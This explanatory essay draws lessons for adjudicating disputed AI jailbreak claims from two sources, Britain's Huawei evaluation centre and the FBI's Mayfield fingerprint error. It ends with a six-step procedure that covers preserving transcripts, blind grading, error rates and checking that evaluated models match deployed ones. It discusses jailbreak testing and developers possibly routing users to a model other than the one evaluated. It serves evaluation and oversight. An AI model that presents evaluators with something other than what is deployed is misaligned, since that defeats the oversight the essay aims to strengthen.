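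Darroch's argument for access is a good one, because an examiner without the code can find far fewer flaws. But it accepts less independence in exchange for that access. Darroch tried to limit the loss of independence by having GCHQ lead the selection of the centre's senior staff and by recommending an oversight board. The government would employ the resident examiners proposed for AI companies, but this would avoid the trade-off only if developers gave them equally full access.

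### The board and the auditors

The HCSEC Oversight Board first met in 2014. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) lists 11 seats. The head of the NCSC was the chair and a Huawei executive the deputy chair. Two more Huawei managers had seats, as did the centre's managing director, the NCSC's technical director, three officials from other parts of government, and representatives of BT and Vodafone. Members tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if they failed. Each year the board reported to the National Security Adviser on the centre's competence and independence.

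The NCSC itself reviewed the centre's technical competence. The board hired the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence, and the government paid. Security-cleared auditors checked whether Huawei's headquarters could improperly influence the centre's spending, hiring, purchasing, plans or reports. They did not assess the quality of the tests, access to the centre's building and computers, or whether the arrangement made sense. So a clean audit could not rule out that someone at Huawei was reading the examiners' files.

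Every audit from 2018 to 2021 was broadly favourable, but the auditors found lapses. In 2019, three reports on low-impact flaws reached Huawei before the NCSC and the operators had them. The centre then changed its software to prevent this from happening again. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) adds that in 2020 Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware requested. Huawei also allowed the letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money and staff to lapse. The board considered these lapses harmless and was more worried about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine.

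### What the examiners found

The Register's *Huawei networking kit gets the green light from Blighty's spooks* (2015) describes the HCSEC Oversight Board's first report as a clean bill of health. The board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the centre's work had provided assurance that risks were "sufficiently mitigated", but in 2018 the board offered only "limited assurance".

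| Report | Year examined | Product evaluations | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | 27 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 2018 | 39 | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2020 | 2019 | 42 | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2021 | 2020 | 24, because of the pandemic | Individual flaws repaired; no overall improvement in quality |

"Limited assurance" was a judgement about whether Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment in the long term. The board stressed that this judgement did not mean British networks had become more vulnerable since the previous year. Operators could plan around known flaws, and their other defences made those flaws harder to reach.

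In 2018 the centre, which then had 38 staff, told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. It reported significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better tools and a few badly written components, so the rise wasn't evidence that Huawei's products were getting worse.

Some of the flaws were basic, such as default passwords, but the HCSEC Oversight Board was more concerned about how Huawei wrote and maintained its software. Its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives the example of a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. One version of the station's software contained 70 complete and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, the encryption software that had the Heartbleed flaw. With so many copies, a programmer who repairs one can easily miss another. A later version had only six complete and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared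 to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

The examiners also checked how the base station copied data in memory. Unsafe copying functions don't check that the data will fit in its destination, so they may write past the end, which can let an attacker take control. The examiners found more than 5,000 uses of safe functions, which Huawei's own rules called for, and more than 600 uses of unsafe ones, about 11% of the total.

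Some programmers had kept the name of a safe function but added an instruction that replaced it with an unsafe one. A search of the source code for unsafe functions would miss these calls, but the examiners had counted the functions in the finished program, where the replacement had already happened. The board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". A programmer might also have done it just to make old code compile, but it was at least a serious failure of supervision.

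### The flaws of 2019

In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-access products, which connect homes and offices to the network. An attacker could reach the flaws from the user's side. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) attributes them to very poor code, made more dangerous by an old operating system that lacked modern defences. Operators had to take "extraordinary action" to limit the risk.

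Huawei released a patch on time, but the patch added a command that could switch off some of the product's other protections. The NCSC had also told Huawei to rewrite the faulty code completely, but Huawei rewrote only part of it at first. By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed all these flaws, and the centre had examined the rewritten code again. Without that second examination, Huawei could have truthfully announced a patch while leaving the product with a new weakness.

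The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect itself first, and it did this once in 2019. The board did not identify the flaw, though those found in the fixed-access products are obvious candidates.

This exception deserves more attention than it got, because GCHQ also breaks into foreign networks. Huawei equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013, so the centre was sending GCHQ a steady supply of flaws, some of which it might have wanted to keep for its own use. Simultaneous reporting was a good safeguard because Huawei could start on a repair straight away. The board's reports contain no sign that GCHQ exploited any of the flaws, but they also omit how long Huawei had to wait in 2019.

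### Matching the examined code to the network

For years, the examiners couldn't show that the source code they read matched the code running in British networks. A program called a compiler turns source code into a binary, the file of instructions that the equipment follows. Huawei compiled its products in China and gave the centre the source code separately. If the source code didn't match the binaries, even a perfect review of it would miss whatever was different in the networks.

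The usual check is to compile the source code independently, with the same tools and settings, and compare the result with the manufacturer's binary. The two files can differ, since a compiler may insert the date, for example, but the examiners must be able to explain every difference. The board called this binary equivalence.

The centre first tried it in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and delivered it in 2017. Every new package contained more code than the old one. The examiners were therefore still working from incomplete code when the board issued its favourable report in 2015. Huawei may have had an innocent reason for leaving out features nobody in Britain had bought, but the missing code could have contained anything the company wanted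 to hide.

The complete code didn't solve the problem, because Huawei itself couldn't reliably produce the same binary twice. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its compilers gave different results each time. By mid-2018 the centre had matched one product to its source code, but no operator could install that version. It had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, and the board reported the same number for 2020. Huawei promised to extend this to all its official releases for British operators from December 2020. The NCSC doubted this would last, because Huawei was doing it as a special project for Britain instead of changing its normal process.

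In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each one, which made the work harder. Even a match shows only that the examiners have the right program, and the board pointed out that it gives no assurance that the program is secure.

For AI, the equivalent question is whether the model and safeguards an evaluator tests are the ones the public uses. A model's weights are easier to match than Huawei's software because nobody has to compile them. The evaluator can compare a digital fingerprint of the tested file with one of the file on the developer's servers. But the evaluator also has to check each classifier, its threshold and any hidden instructions the developer gives the model in the same way. It then has to confirm that ordinary users' requests go to those files, since a developer may send some requests to another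 model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

AI is harder to check in another respect. British operators had Huawei's equipment in their own buildings, so they could supply the binary in use. A closed AI model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so an evaluator has to inspect those computers or trust the developer. Sending the same prompts through an ordinary account can reveal only the larger differences between the evaluated model and the deployed one. A match confirmed before release may also no longer hold when someone reports a jailbreak.

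### Huawei's objections and its $2 billion promise

In 2016 the centre reported on Huawei's disorganised build process, and Huawei rejected the findings. The dispute resembled one between a jailbreak tester and a developer, except that these testers could keep investigating. They tried to match more products and traced each failure to its cause. When the board met in Shanghai in June 2018, the NCSC chose OpenSSL as a test case and had searches run on Huawei's live development database. The searches found far too many permitted versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws. Huawei had just presented its official procedure, so the searches directly tested whether its engineers followed it.

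Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". The board had already asked Huawei for a plan to repair just the 4G base station. Huawei sent a document that mostly described its existing procedures, and made no real progress when given another four weeks. The board noted that Huawei had been making similar promises since 2012.

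The centre could verify individual repairs much better than the larger promise. Huawei fixed all the flaws that the centre reported in 2020. Huawei and the operators also replaced or updated circuit boards that used an outdated operating system, completing 17% of them by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% came off the list without a repair because they reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to do.

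By early 2020, the NCSC had seen neither a credible plan for the $2 billion programme nor a reasonable allocation of the money. The next report listed the programme among topics from previous years and did not assess it again. Particular products had improved, but the centre never found evidence that Huawei had changed how it developed software in general.

Huawei (2019) presented the 2019 report as confirmation that its equipment had no "backdoors". The board had written only that the NCSC did not believe the defects it had found came from Chinese state interference. The examiners could not rule out a back door, because they could not match the code they had examined to the code running on the network. China might not have needed one, since ordinary flaws can also let an attacker in. Huawei was selective again in 2021, when it praised the "sustained progress" in a report that found no overall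 improvement, as quoted in Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*.

### What the public could learn from secret work

The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) calls the board's 2019 report the most detailed public statement any government had made about security flaws in Huawei products. The centre gave the full details of each flaw to the people who had to deal with it. The board published its conclusions, rough totals, and examples such as the 70 copies of OpenSSL, which explained the problem without helping attackers much. None of the reports from 2018 to 2021 had a secret annex, so readers could see the board's whole analysis, but not the evidence behind it.

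Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests, but they had reason to believe the findings because the board, which included Huawei executives, agreed its reports unanimously. A company has little reason to admit to serious engineering failures that it could credibly deny. An AI developer and the tester could likewise sign a joint statement of the technical facts, even if they still disagreed about what to do.

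The findings justified demanding repairs from Huawei, but they did not show whether its competitors' equipment was safer. Britain had no comparable centre for Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's main European rivals, and a team that spends years looking for flaws in one company's products will find plenty.

### Whether Huawei's money affected the results

Huawei paid for reports that became steadily more damaging to it, so its money didn't buy favourable findings after 2017. Its funding of the centre also rose. The 2018 budget was 60% higher than 2017's, partly because the centre was moving to a new building. It is harder to rule out that the funding influenced the earlier, milder reports, though incomplete code and less experience could explain their mildness just as well.

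Huawei had more influence over how much the centre could examine. It agreed the annual budget with the centre, supplied the equipment and code, and had to renew the managing director's authority. Ernst & Young didn't assess whether the agreed budget was large enough. A company that wanted fewer findings could much more easily deliver hardware late than make security-cleared staff change a report. Huawei's late deliveries don't prove that it intended to reduce findings, and only one was reported to have delayed an evaluation in 2019. But an AI evaluator that depends on a developer for computing time or special access could face the same problem.

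The NCSC also had an interest in the arrangement, because it had helped design it and led the board that assessed it. It described the centre as "world-class" every year and treated the discovery of serious flaws as a sign that the system was working. That was partly true, since the centre did find them. But Huawei kept making the same kinds of mistakes, and neither the NCSC nor Huawei had much reason to suggest that examining finished products might be a poor way to correct them.

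### The removal of Huawei from 5G

Two reports of limited assurance persuaded the British government to restrict Huawei but not to ban it. In January 2020 it decided to let operators keep using Huawei in less sensitive parts of their 5G networks, with a cap on the company's share. One of the conditions was that the centre continue its work.

In May the United States tightened its sanctions, limiting Huawei's use of American technology in making chips, so Huawei would have to redesign its products with other components. The NCSC advised that it and the centre might be unable to provide enough assurance about some of the redesigned products. On July 14 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The board had no input into the decision.

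The centre's findings probably made the NCSC more pessimistic about the redesigned products. Huawei's engineering varied so much between products that the examiners couldn't assume a new one would resemble those they knew. Washington and Conservative members of Parliament also pushed hard for a ban, so the technical advice may not have been the only reason for it. But the government had already known about the poor engineering in January, and the new sanctions were the main change by July.

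American sanctions had already disrupted the centre. It was part of Huawei's British company when the United States added that company to its trade blacklist in 2019, and it then had trouble buying some of the tools it needed to test Huawei's equipment. In November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that wasn't on the list, though Huawei still indirectly owned it.

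## Forensic science: the Mayfield error and the standards that followed

The examiners in Banbury could return to the same Huawei products for years, which gave them a good chance of catching their own mistakes, but a fingerprint examiner's mistake can put someone in jail within weeks. In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because three of its examiners had wrongly agreed that a fingerprint on a bag of detonators in Spain was his. The case led forensic scientists to measure how often they make such errors and to tighten the rules for checking one another's work. An adjudicator of AI disputes could borrow many of those rules.

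### Four experts and one wrong answer

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. The Spanish National Police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators connected to the attack and asked the FBI for help through Interpol. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs what went wrong.

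An FBI computer compared one of the prints with millions on file and returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield's fourth. A search like this returns the closest prints even if the right person isn't in the database, and a bigger database is more likely to contain a confusingly similar print from the wrong person. An automated search for jailbreaks has the same weakness. If software tries thousands of prompts and keeps the answers that a grader scores as most harmful, it will also keep the ones the grader is most likely to misjudge.

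Terry Green, the first examiner, compared the prints side by side. Examiners look for points where a ridge ends or splits, and Green found as many as ten that lined up unusually well. He then started to reason backwards from Mayfield's print, seeing its clear features in murky parts of the print from the bag and counting them as further similarities. The upper left part of the print from the bag didn't match Mayfield's at all. Under the FBI's rules, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out an identification. The examiners attributed the mismatch to a separate touch, perhaps by another finger, although the ridges and the pressure were consistent across the gap.

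John Massey, the second examiner, verified the identification knowing that Green had already made it, and the head of their unit agreed. The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office.

On April 13 the FBI learned that the Spanish comparison was "negativo". Two days later, without having asked for the reasons, its examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". An FBI examiner went to Madrid on April 21 to explain the identification, and the Spanish police agreed to look again. When the FBI asked a court for permission to arrest Mayfield, it said it believed the Spanish police were satisfied with the identification.

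The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. The court appointed its own expert on May 17, and two days later that expert agreed with the FBI. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went home on May 20, and the government later paid him $2 million.

The FBI laboratory still found it hard to admit the mistake. On May 24 it withdrew the identification but declared the print of "no value", partly on the theory that it could match either Mayfield or Daoud. That left Mayfield under suspicion and undermined the Spanish identification of Daoud. The laboratory didn't formally identify the print as Daoud's until July. Consultants to the Office of the Inspector General said identifying him wasn't difficult, even from the image the FBI had used to identify Mayfield.

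### Whether the verifier's knowledge mattered

The inspector general did not find compelling evidence that Massey's knowledge of the first result had caused the error. Massey declined an interview, and no rule had required him to write down his reasoning. The inspector general also gave weight to the fact that the court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to offend, made the same mistake. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened disagreed and called the verification "tainted".

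The inspector general's argument works better against pressure to support a colleague than against the expectation of a match. The court's expert was an outsider and free of that pressure, but he had been asked to review the FBI's identification, so he could still have expected to see a match. The Spanish examiners presumably knew the FBI's answer too, yet they rejected it. We therefore can't tell from this case how much knowing the answer mattered, but the case does show that three further opinions added much less assurance than they seemed to.

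The inspector general recommended blind verification and wanted examiners to record what they saw in a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's. A stricter numerical threshold would not necessarily have helped, because the examiners thought they had at least 15 matching points, and Spain and several other countries required only 12. Similarly, a threshold for calling a jailbreak universal may not help if the graders already know which answer to expect.

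Background information about Mayfield also played a part. The examiners didn't know his religion when they made the identification, but they had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case by the time the Spanish disagreed. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have reconsidered the identification more sceptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American advertisements. Someone reproducing a jailbreak similarly needs the prompts but doesn't need to know that the tester works for a competitor or that the White House distrusts the developer.

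### Experiments on bias and error

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used the Mayfield case to test how context affects fingerprint examiners. Five experienced examiners agreed to be tested at an unannounced time during the next year. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in 2000, and two other experts independently confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then showed each examiner the old pair, saying it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case.

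The examiners were told to ignore this story and judge only the prints. One again found a match, three found a definite non-match, and one now thought there was too little information to decide.

The experiment had no comparison group, so some examiners might have changed their minds without the story. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* gives an idea of how often that happens. Its authors retested examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated 89% of their matches. If each of the five had an 11% chance of changing a match anyway, the chance of four or more doing so would be

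5 × 0.11⁴ × 0.89 + 0.11⁵ ≈ 0.07%.

Five years is a longer gap, and these prints may have been harder to compare, but ordinary inconsistency is still unlikely to explain the result. The experiment is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect, because few examiners hear anything as suggestive as the Madrid story. When the same group tested six more examiners with everyday cues, such as a suspect's confession, only about one decision in six changed.

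The FBI's review of the Mayfield case recommended measuring how accurate examiners are. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011) describes the resulting test, in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs matched. They chose difficult non-matching pairs from the results of searches in an FBI database covering 58 million people, the kind of search that had produced Mayfield's name.

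The examiners declared six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They made the opposite error much more often, wrongly ruling out 7.5% of true matches. Examiners' own accounts were not a reliable measure of this error, since 85% of them made it at least once in the test but 65% said they weren't aware of ever having made it since their training.

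No two examiners declared the same false match, so a second, independent examination would have caught all six. Missed matches overlapped more. If these errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly rule out a true match in

0.075² ≈ 0.56%

of cases. The researchers estimated 0.85%, because some pairs tend to mislead everyone. Two AI laboratories that use the same automated grader would probably share even more of their errors.

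The researchers added that verification is blind only if the laboratory sends non-matches and inconclusive cases as well as matches. If it sends only matches, the second examiner knows the first result without being told.

The examiners in this study knew they were taking a test, and most had volunteered, so they may have done better than usual. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report that a newer test gave 156 examiners 100 pairs each. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025) reports that false matches made up 0.2% of responses to its non-matching pairs, so false matches still appear to be rare.

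An error rate also depends on how researchers count inconclusive answers. In a study of handwriting experts, 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions gave a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that this treated inconclusive answers as correct. Without them, the rate was 114 in 3,166, or 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they hadn't counted inconclusive answers as correct when calculating correct matches either, and that they had also reported the rate he preferred. Either method is reasonable if readers can see which one was used. A jailbreak tester also has to decide how to count vague answers and attempts that end in a suspended account.

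### The reports of 2009 and 2016

In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source with high certainty. The council considered the standard procedure for comparing fingerprints too vague to guarantee that two examiners would reach the same result. It recommended mandatory accreditation, public laboratories outside the control of police and prosecutors, and an independent federal institute for forensic science, which Congress never created.

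The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology went further in September 2016 by separating two questions that courts had often run together.

- Foundational validity: have studies with known answers shown that the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and measured how often it is wrong?
- Validity as applied: did this examiner have the ability to use the method reliably, and actually do so in this case?

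The council accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid but warned that its error rate was higher than many jurors would expect. It calculated from the 2011 study that the false positive rate, excluding inconclusive answers, could be as high as 1 in 306. A smaller Florida study gave a figure of 1 in 18, though clerical mistakes may have inflated it. The council rejected bite-mark comparison and said that firearms analysis needed more evidence. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) says the 2011 study still influences how the justice system understands the reliability of forensic testimony.

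The distinction is useful for AI because a skilled team can apply a bad test. In a jailbreak dispute, foundational validity would mean that the grader had correctly sorted answers whose harmfulness was already known. Validity as applied would mean that the team had used the grader on the right model, with the right settings and an agreed number of attempts. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* treats foundational validity as a matter of degree, which suits AI testing better than pass or fail because many graders are accurate enough for some claims but not for others.

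The National District Attorneys Association objected to the 2016 report, accusing the council of usurping the courts' role and ignoring a large body of research. The FBI called the council's criteria subjective and said the council had overlooked studies that met them. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations about what evidence courts should admit.

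The council replied in January 2017. It agreed that judges decide what evidence to admit but maintained that scientific validity is a question for scientists. It had also asked its critics for the missing studies and reported that the Justice Department had none to add. In 2021, the department rejected the idea that only large tests of examiners can validate a method or establish its error rate.

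The prosecutors were right that an average error rate across 169 examiners doesn't measure how likely a particular examiner was to be wrong about a particular print. But that is a reason to collect more evidence about the examiner, and experience alone can't provide it if examiners rarely learn of their mistakes. The FBI also weakened its strongest factual objection by not naming the studies it said the council had missed. Prosecutors had an obvious interest in keeping the evidence they relied on, as AI developers have in keeping tests that show their safeguards working.

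### Accreditation and Britain's regulator

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories, including many forensic ones. It requires a laboratory to protect its impartiality, validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and keep records that would let someone repeat the work. An outside accreditation body inspects the laboratory and approves it for specific tests, so approval for drug analysis doesn't cover fingerprints.

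Accreditation makes careless work less likely but doesn't guarantee a correct result. The FBI laboratory was accredited when it wrongly identified Mayfield. In 2021 Washington, D.C.'s crime laboratory lost its accreditation after outside examiners disputed its finding that the same gun had fired cartridges in two killings. The accreditation body found credible evidence that the laboratory had concealed information from its inspectors, but the first warning came from the outside examiners, who had re-examined the cartridges.

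Accredited laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which they examine samples whose origin the organiser knows. Most examiners know when they are taking one, and the head of a leading test supplier told the 2016 council that the forensic community preferred easy tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center instead hides test cases in its examiners' ordinary work. CSAFE (2025), a centre for forensic statistics, reports that Houston submitted 144 such cases, containing 376 prints, over two years.

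An AI evaluator could face the same kind of check. An outside body might ask CAISI or UK AISI for what looked like a routine evaluation of an open model, which would contain a hidden bypass that worked on a known share of requests. It could also send another model with the bypass removed. The results would show whether the evaluator could find a real weakness and whether it reported one that wasn't there.

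England and Wales give their forensic standards legal force. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 put the regulator on a statutory basis, and a binding code that requires accreditation for many kinds of forensic work took effect in October 2023. If the regulator believes that someone's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or trial, it can investigate and order them to stop until they correct the problem. They can appeal to a tribunal. Breaking the code doesn't automatically make evidence inadmissible, but a court can take the breach into account. The regulator therefore enforces standards in laboratories and leaves individual disputes to the courts. A similar role would be more realistic for an AI regulator with few technical staff than retesting every contested jailbreak.

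AI researchers have begun borrowing from these traditions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that attacks on AI systems should be part of a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, based on established software practice. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) proposes building such attacks into ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, to produce "certification-grade evidence". That standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work, including internal audits and procedures for correcting problems. A developer could meet it and still use an inaccurate grader, so the laboratory standard is the better model for settling a disputed result.

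### What a US court would ask

American judges have screened scientific evidence more actively since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals. The Court told them to consider whether a method can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards controlling its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The last two requirements closely resemble the 2016 council's two kinds of validity. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

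Passing this test only allows an expert to testify. In a lawsuit over a jailbreak, both the tester's expert and the developer's might pass, and the jury would still have to choose between them. But before the trial, each side would have to explain how many attempts it made, how it graded them and what its error rate was. Neither Anthropic nor the government published any of this in the Fable 5 dispute.

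Rule 702 may not cover a computer's conclusion if no expert presents it. For example, a technician might testify that an automated grader flagged 40 of 300 answers as harmful, but be unable to explain how the grader works. A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to such evidence. The law firm Proskauer reports that the advisory committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal, with only the Justice Department opposed. The department thought the existing rule already covered AI evidence and that the new one addressed speculative future needs.

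After the public comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May but decided not to move it forward yet. The new version would normally require an expert, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under a draft note, judges should consider whether the system's records allow someone to reproduce or audit its output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether the opposing side had access.

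Those are the right questions for a disputed AI test, but courts may wait a long time for the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from an advocacy group. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

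Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee had doubted that hearsay law would help, because its main remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. For an automated grader, an error rate would be more informative than cross-examination, so the committee's approach fits jailbreak disputes better.

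### A procedure for a disputed jailbreak

Suppose a tester reports that phrasing requests a certain way makes a closed model write working exploit code, and the developer denies it. An adjudicator could adapt the forensic rules as follows.

1. Record the model version and settings. This step fails without the developer's help. The fingerprint from Madrid stayed the same, so the inspector general's consultants could examine it long after Mayfield's release. A closed model may not. The tester can note the date, the account type and the visible settings, but the developer has to save working copies of the model and its classifiers on the day the report arrives.

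2. Preserve the transcripts. This works for AI, with some gaps. The tester saves every prompt and answer, including failures, and gives a digital fingerprint of the file to a third party. The developer's logs provide a second record if the developer hasn't deleted them. Only the developer can supply the classifiers' scores and any hidden instructions to the model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) used no proprietary data and has public code, but an adjudicator can't expect that much openness when the transcripts contain a working attack.

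3. Fix the success criterion before the decisive test. This also works. Both sides agree in writing on what the code must do, how many attempts each team gets, and how to count unclear answers. The agreement does the same job as making an examiner mark the ridges before seeing a suspect's print. The tester's earlier successes shouldn't count towards the success rate, because the tester may have decided what to call a success after seeing the answers.

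4. Have a second team test without knowing the first result. This works only partly. The second team has to know the technique to use it, and may guess that someone has already made it work. The adjudicator can make the guess less useful by mixing the disputed technique with one that is known to work and another that is known to fail. It is easier to blind the graders, who can receive the answers in random order without learning which technique produced them. Blinding becomes harder once a dispute is public. CAISI tested Fable 5's repaired safeguards after the government had acted on the NSA's reported conclusion.

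5. Report error rates. This step fails for some kinds of harm. Fingerprint researchers know who left each print, and a tester who plants flaws in a program knows where they are. Nobody can safely find out whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work. Researchers have to compare the grader with expert opinion instead, and the experts may be wrong. Error rates for AI graders also go out of date faster than those for human examiners, because new models write different kinds of answers.

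The report should also give the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, because this can be low even with a good grader. If 10 of 1,000 answers were truly harmful, a grader with the same error rates as FAR.AI's would flag about 8 of them and 23 harmless ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be harmful. *AVISE* (2026) cites research that recommended judging repeated tests together and combining human graders with language models.

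6. Let both parties comment before publication. Nothing about AI prevents this. The adjudicator sends the tester and the developer the draft and the evidence behind it, under confidentiality if necessary, and publishes their replies with the finding. If one side produces a conflicting result, the adjudicator first finds out how that side got it. A new examiner who hasn't committed to either answer then looks at the evidence again. The inspector general thought the FBI should have taken both steps when the Spanish result arrived, more than three weeks before it arrested Mayfield.
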